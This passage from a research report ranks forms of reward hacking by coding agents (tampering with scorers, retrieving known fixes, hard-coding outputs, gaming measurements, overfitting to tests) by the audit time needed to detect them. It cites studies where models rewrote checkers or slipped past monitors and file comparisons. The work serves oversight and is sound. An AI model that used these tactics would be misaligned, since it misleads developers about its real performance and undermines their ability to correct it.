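| Tampering: file comparison, harness records and clean rescoring | 83% (borrowed) | 0.4% (borrowed) | 72% | 3 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Retrieval: log filter | 100% of downloads (assumed) | 1.1% (measured) | 78% | 2 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Retrieval: AI judge | 70% (measured) | 16% (measured) | 15% | 19 | 10 | 3.2 |
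| Hard-coding: AI judge | 82% (measured) | 1% (measured) | 43% | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Measurement gaming: second measurement | 50% (assumed) | 5% (assumed) | 56% | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| Overfitting, strict: held-out tests | 50% (measured) | 1% (measured) | 42% | 6 | 50 | 5 |
| Overfitting, broad: comparison with a reference fix | – | – | 29% (measured) | 9 | 20 | 3 |

The false alarm rate for tampering comes from Thaman's manual review. All three false alarms in that review involved agents that listed a directory but didn't use what they found, so the rate for tampering alone may be lower. For the strict count of overfitting, a reviewer spends 20 minutes per flag on the failed test and 30 on the transcript, because they have to establish that the solution relied on the tests.

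The hours don't include building the checks. A team can build a file comparison once and use it for the whole run, but it has to write new tests for every task.

### Are blatant forms cheaper to find?

The hypothesis was that audit time increases in this order: scorer tampering, answer retrieval, hard-coding, measurement gaming and test overfitting. With equal prevalence and no automatic checks, the order holds except that hard-coding takes the least time to find, because a reviewer can read a short program in a third of the time a transcript takes. Overfitting takes about 23 times as long to find as hard-coding. Lower sensitivity accounts for a factor of about four, and reading times account for a factor of six. Because the reading times are assumed, the size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

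The hypothesis mostly fails at measured prevalence. Measurement gaming needs the smallest sample to detect, and tampering needs a larger one than any form except overfitting by the strict count. A common form that reviewers often miss can need a smaller sample than a rare one that they usually recognise. Reviewers with 21% sensitivity need 70 passing solutions to find overfitting by the broad count. Reviewers with 82% sensitivity need 2,435 episodes to find tampering on a hardened harness, where it occurs in 0.15% of episodes.

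After the best checks, the order matches the hypothesis exactly. But the times for tampering, retrieval and hard-coding differ by only 15 minutes, and a small change in any input would reorder them. It is safer to treat these three as tied, with measurement gaming taking somewhat longer to detect and overfitting clearly longer. Blatant forms are quick to detect mainly because a computer can look for them. A person reading transcripts without that help needs days or weeks.

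AI judges that read transcripts do not follow the predicted order either. They detect hard-coding better than leaked answers, and the best judges that Quan and colleagues tested did worst on exploits of the environment. When Deshpande and colleagues ran the same judge repeatedly, its verdicts always agreed on code aimed at particular test cases but agreed only 57.1% of the time on manipulation of the running program. With a judge alone, confirming retrieval takes more than six times as long as confirming hard-coding. Adding the log filter makes retrieval faster to confirm than hard-coding, because a download leaves a record that a program can find without interpreting the transcript.

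### Which inputs change the order

The next table shows how the hours at measured prevalence, without an automatic check, change when one input varies at a time. The ranges for prevalence and sensitivity come from the studies of each form and of reviewers. The last column shows the hours with the assumed reading time halved and doubled.

| Form | Central estimate | Prevalence varies | Sensitivity varies | Reading time varies |
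|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement gaming | 29 | 29 (11.2%) to 68 (4.8%) | 19 (68%) to 63 (21%) | 14 to 57 |
| Answer retrieval | 55 | 4 (55%) to 891 (0.24%) | 51 (75%) to 91 (42%) | 27 to 109 |
| Hard-coding | 68 | 2 (33%) to 122 (0.5%) | 58 (95%) to 132 (42%) | 34 to 135 |
| Scorer tampering | 152 | 107 (1.7%) to 1,218 (0.15%) | 130 (96%) to 283 (44%) | 76 to 303 |
| Test overfitting | 1,018 | 70 (20%, broad count) to 1,018 (1.4%) | 251 (85%) to 1,018 (21%) | 509 to 2,036 |

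Prevalence affects the ranking most. Retrieval can take less audit time to detect than any other form, or more than most, depending on the model and what the agent can access. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports the company Datacurve's analysis of SWE-bench Pro, whose task environments contained each project's full history. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 read the known fix there in more than 12% of the reviewed episodes, while most models did not use it. At 12%, an auditor would need about 18 hours to detect retrieval, less than for any other form. So the drop of under one point that Jain found for Opus 4.6 does not show that the model never looked up fixes.

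A model's effort setting also matters. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 points under Jain's strict harness at high effort and 9.1 points at the highest effort. Agents can still find answers in leftover files when a sandbox has no network. Leaked information made up 24% of the exploits in Thaman's experiment, or about 1.6% of runs. At that rate, a reviewer would need about 137 hours of reading to find retrieval, close to the figure for tampering.

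Measurement gaming is the quickest form to detect only if the team samples from tasks that reward speed. If those tasks make up a tenth of the run and the team samples from the whole run, the prevalence falls to about 1.1% and the audit time rises from 29 hours to 290.

Overfitting is harder to move from last place. It stays there even if reading takes half as long or if reviewers recognise 46% of cases instead of 21%. It moves up if the team uses the broad count, or if tampering becomes as rare as it is on a hardened harness. Giving reviewers a reference fix could have a larger effect, because it makes them more accurate and faster. If they recognised 85% of overfitted solutions in ten minutes each, detecting overfitting at a prevalence of 1% would take 59 hours, slightly less than hard-coding. The developers in Le and colleagues' study were faster still, but they judged small patches and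 only had to decide whether each was correct.

Some changes also alter the ranking after flags are checked. If every form has a prevalence of 1%, measurement gaming takes the longest to detect, at eight hours, because its assumed false alarm rate of 5% then produces about ten false flags for every real one. For overfitting, the 1% false alarm rate comes from short contest problems. In whole software projects, better tests reject about 20% of passing solutions, and most of those may contain ordinary bugs. If the tests reject 20% of honest solutions and 72% of overfitted ones, the reviewer has to check 61 flags to find one that meets the strict definition, which takes 51 hours instead of five.

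### Objections to ranking by audit time

Audits exist to prevent harm, but audit time does not measure it, so the people responsible for a training run have to add their own estimate of the harm per case. Without that estimate, the hours can be misleading, since a form that takes longer to find may be too rare to do much harm. If a form becomes half as common, finding a case takes about twice as long, but the form does half as much damage in total.

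A more damaging objection is that many of the inputs come from staged cases. Experimenters planted faults, told agents to look for exploits or built tasks that were easy to game. If models and reviewers behave differently in real runs, the hours may not apply there.

Planting opportunities to cheat affects how often models game a task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and its AI judges classified 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking. A prompt about the validity of the work lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. The ranking does not use that rate, but it uses rates from EvilGenie and Thaman's benchmark, which also give agents opportunities to cheat. These rates may not overstate how often models game longer tasks. Gabor and colleagues point out that METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5, or 2.3%, about three times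 the model's rate on EvilGenie's clear problems.

Staged cases may also be easier to recognise, but this is less certain because nobody has compared them directly with cases from a real training run. If staging makes every form easier to recognise by the same factor, the hours are too low but the order holds at equal prevalence. The order changes only if real cases of one form are much better hidden than staged ones, which could happen if training has taught a model to disguise that form. A team can test part of this by copying real cases from its earlier runs into reviewers' piles and timing how long reviewers take to find them.

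The remaining objection is that if developers penalise the gaming that auditors catch, the gaming that remains will be harder to find. Auditors mostly catch the forms that are easy to detect, so training will discourage those forms and leave the others. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports experiments in which penalising what a monitor flagged often left hacking in place, although better-designed interventions reduced it.

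But a penalty on one form can also reduce another. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle, change its numbers or rewrite the checker. Every false pass required an edit to one of the two files, so comparing them with the originals could catch all the gaming. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to rewrite the checker in almost every attempt. The team then tested it on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and 38% of its solutions that passed the visible tests contained hard-coded answers or similar tricks. Penalising file edits during the puzzle training lowered this rate to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

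The penalty did not remove the second form, since the model's rate on HumanEval had been 3% before any of this training. The result also comes from one fairly small model, in which training on file edits had itself encouraged hard-coding. A penalty on file edits has no obvious way of reducing overfitting that arises from weak tests instead. Developers who act on an audit should therefore recalculate the ranking afterwards with new estimates of prevalence.

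### Whether one form predicts another

If models that tamper also tend to overfit, a team could search for tampering, which takes little effort, and treat any it finds as a warning of overfitting. Training experiments give this some support. Khalifa and colleagues found more hard-coding in all three models they tested after the puzzle training, although the puzzle had no test outputs to hard-code. They conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the measure.

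EleutherAI tested this with more kinds of exploit, training models on examples of 13 kinds and testing them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, models from the Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families both found about 35% of them. Without that request, the GPT-OSS model still exploited about 25% of cases but the Qwen model exploited fewer than 5%, so how far gaming spreads depends on the model.

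Gaming can also spread beyond code. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Detectors carried over less well than the behaviour did. A detector trained on one of these two kinds of gaming did only slightly better than chance on the other. A judge that finds one form well may therefore be of little use for finding the other.

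Two other studies had similar results. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) trained models on harmless examples of gaming, and Thaman reports that the models then gamed new tasks and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. Khalifa and colleagues report that the Claude models MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied also misbehaved more widely after learning to hack coding tasks. That result does not show which other forms of gaming an auditor should expect.

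Comparisons between finished models show a different pattern. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle and planted opportunities to cheat in it, including a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's code. A program recorded each use of them, so the results did not depend on a judge. GPT-5.4 mini never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 40% of its trials. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the solution in 56.3% of trials and exploited the bug in 32%.

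Across the 12 models that Roth and colleagues tested, the correlation between these two rates is about 0.01. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.57 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. But a low rate of one form does not reliably indicate a low rate of another.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, and told them not to modify the test file. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its episodes by fitting its solutions to the bad test, but never edited the file. Alibaba's Qwen model edited it in 18 episodes. An auditor who only compared files would have judged GPT-5.6 Sol the more honest of the two.

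The two kinds of evidence are compatible because training that rewards one form can make a model more willing to use others, even if models trained differently favour different forms. A confirmed case of tampering is therefore a good reason to check the same model for hard-coding and overfitting, though these checks are still worth doing when tampering is absent.

### How to divide 40 hours

Suppose the team has 40 reviewing hours for the run of 10,000 episodes and wants to know which forms are present. Without automatic checks, that is enough time only for measurement gaming. If the reviewers read 80 random episodes at half an hour each, they would have a 55% chance of catching tampering at the measured prevalence. If they spent those hours looking for overfitting instead, they would have about an 11% chance of finding it.

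The team should therefore run the automatic checks on all 10,000 episodes first, then use its hours to review the results. In the table, "enough" means a 95% chance of confirming at least one case.

| Work | Hours | What the hours cover |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering flags | 1 | 12 flags, enough even if only 0.15% of episodes contain tampering |
| Retrieval flags | 4 | 24 flags, enough even if the team has an AI judge but no log filter |
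| Hard-coding flags | 1 | 12 flags, twice as many as the measured figures require |
| Measurement gaming flags | 3 | 12 flags, enough even if the check flags 20% of honest episodes |
| Solutions that fail held-out or new tests | 15 | 18 solutions, enough if at least 15% of them are overfitted |
| Random episodes that no check flagged | 16 | 32 episodes, enough for anything that reviewers would recognise in at least 9% of them |

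Tampering, retrieval and hard-coding get only six hours between them, although they take the least time to find. With more hours, reviewers would mostly confirm more cases of forms the team already knows are present. They should stop at the first confirmed case of each form and move the remaining time to overfitting. If the measured figures apply, the four searches other than overfitting will take about two of their nine hours, leaving about seven for overfitting.

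Those seven hours matter most if the run consists of whole software projects, where only about one rejected solution in 20 may meet the strict definition of overfitting. At that rate, checking the planned 18 solutions gives a 59% chance of finding a case. The team can check eight more in the seven hours, which raises the chance to 73%. If no task in the run rewards speed, the three hours for measurement gaming should also go to checking for overfitting.

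The last 16 hours are better spent on 32 random episodes than on overfitting, because the checks that fill the other 24 hours can only find what they were designed to detect. A sample that small reveals little about rare gaming, but it can expose common gaming that the checks miss. In a run like Ozer and Nti's, where a model fits its solutions to bad tests in most episodes, a file comparison would flag nothing, and held-out tests with the same fault would pass every solution. A reviewer who knew what the tasks asked for would probably notice the problem within the first few random episodes.
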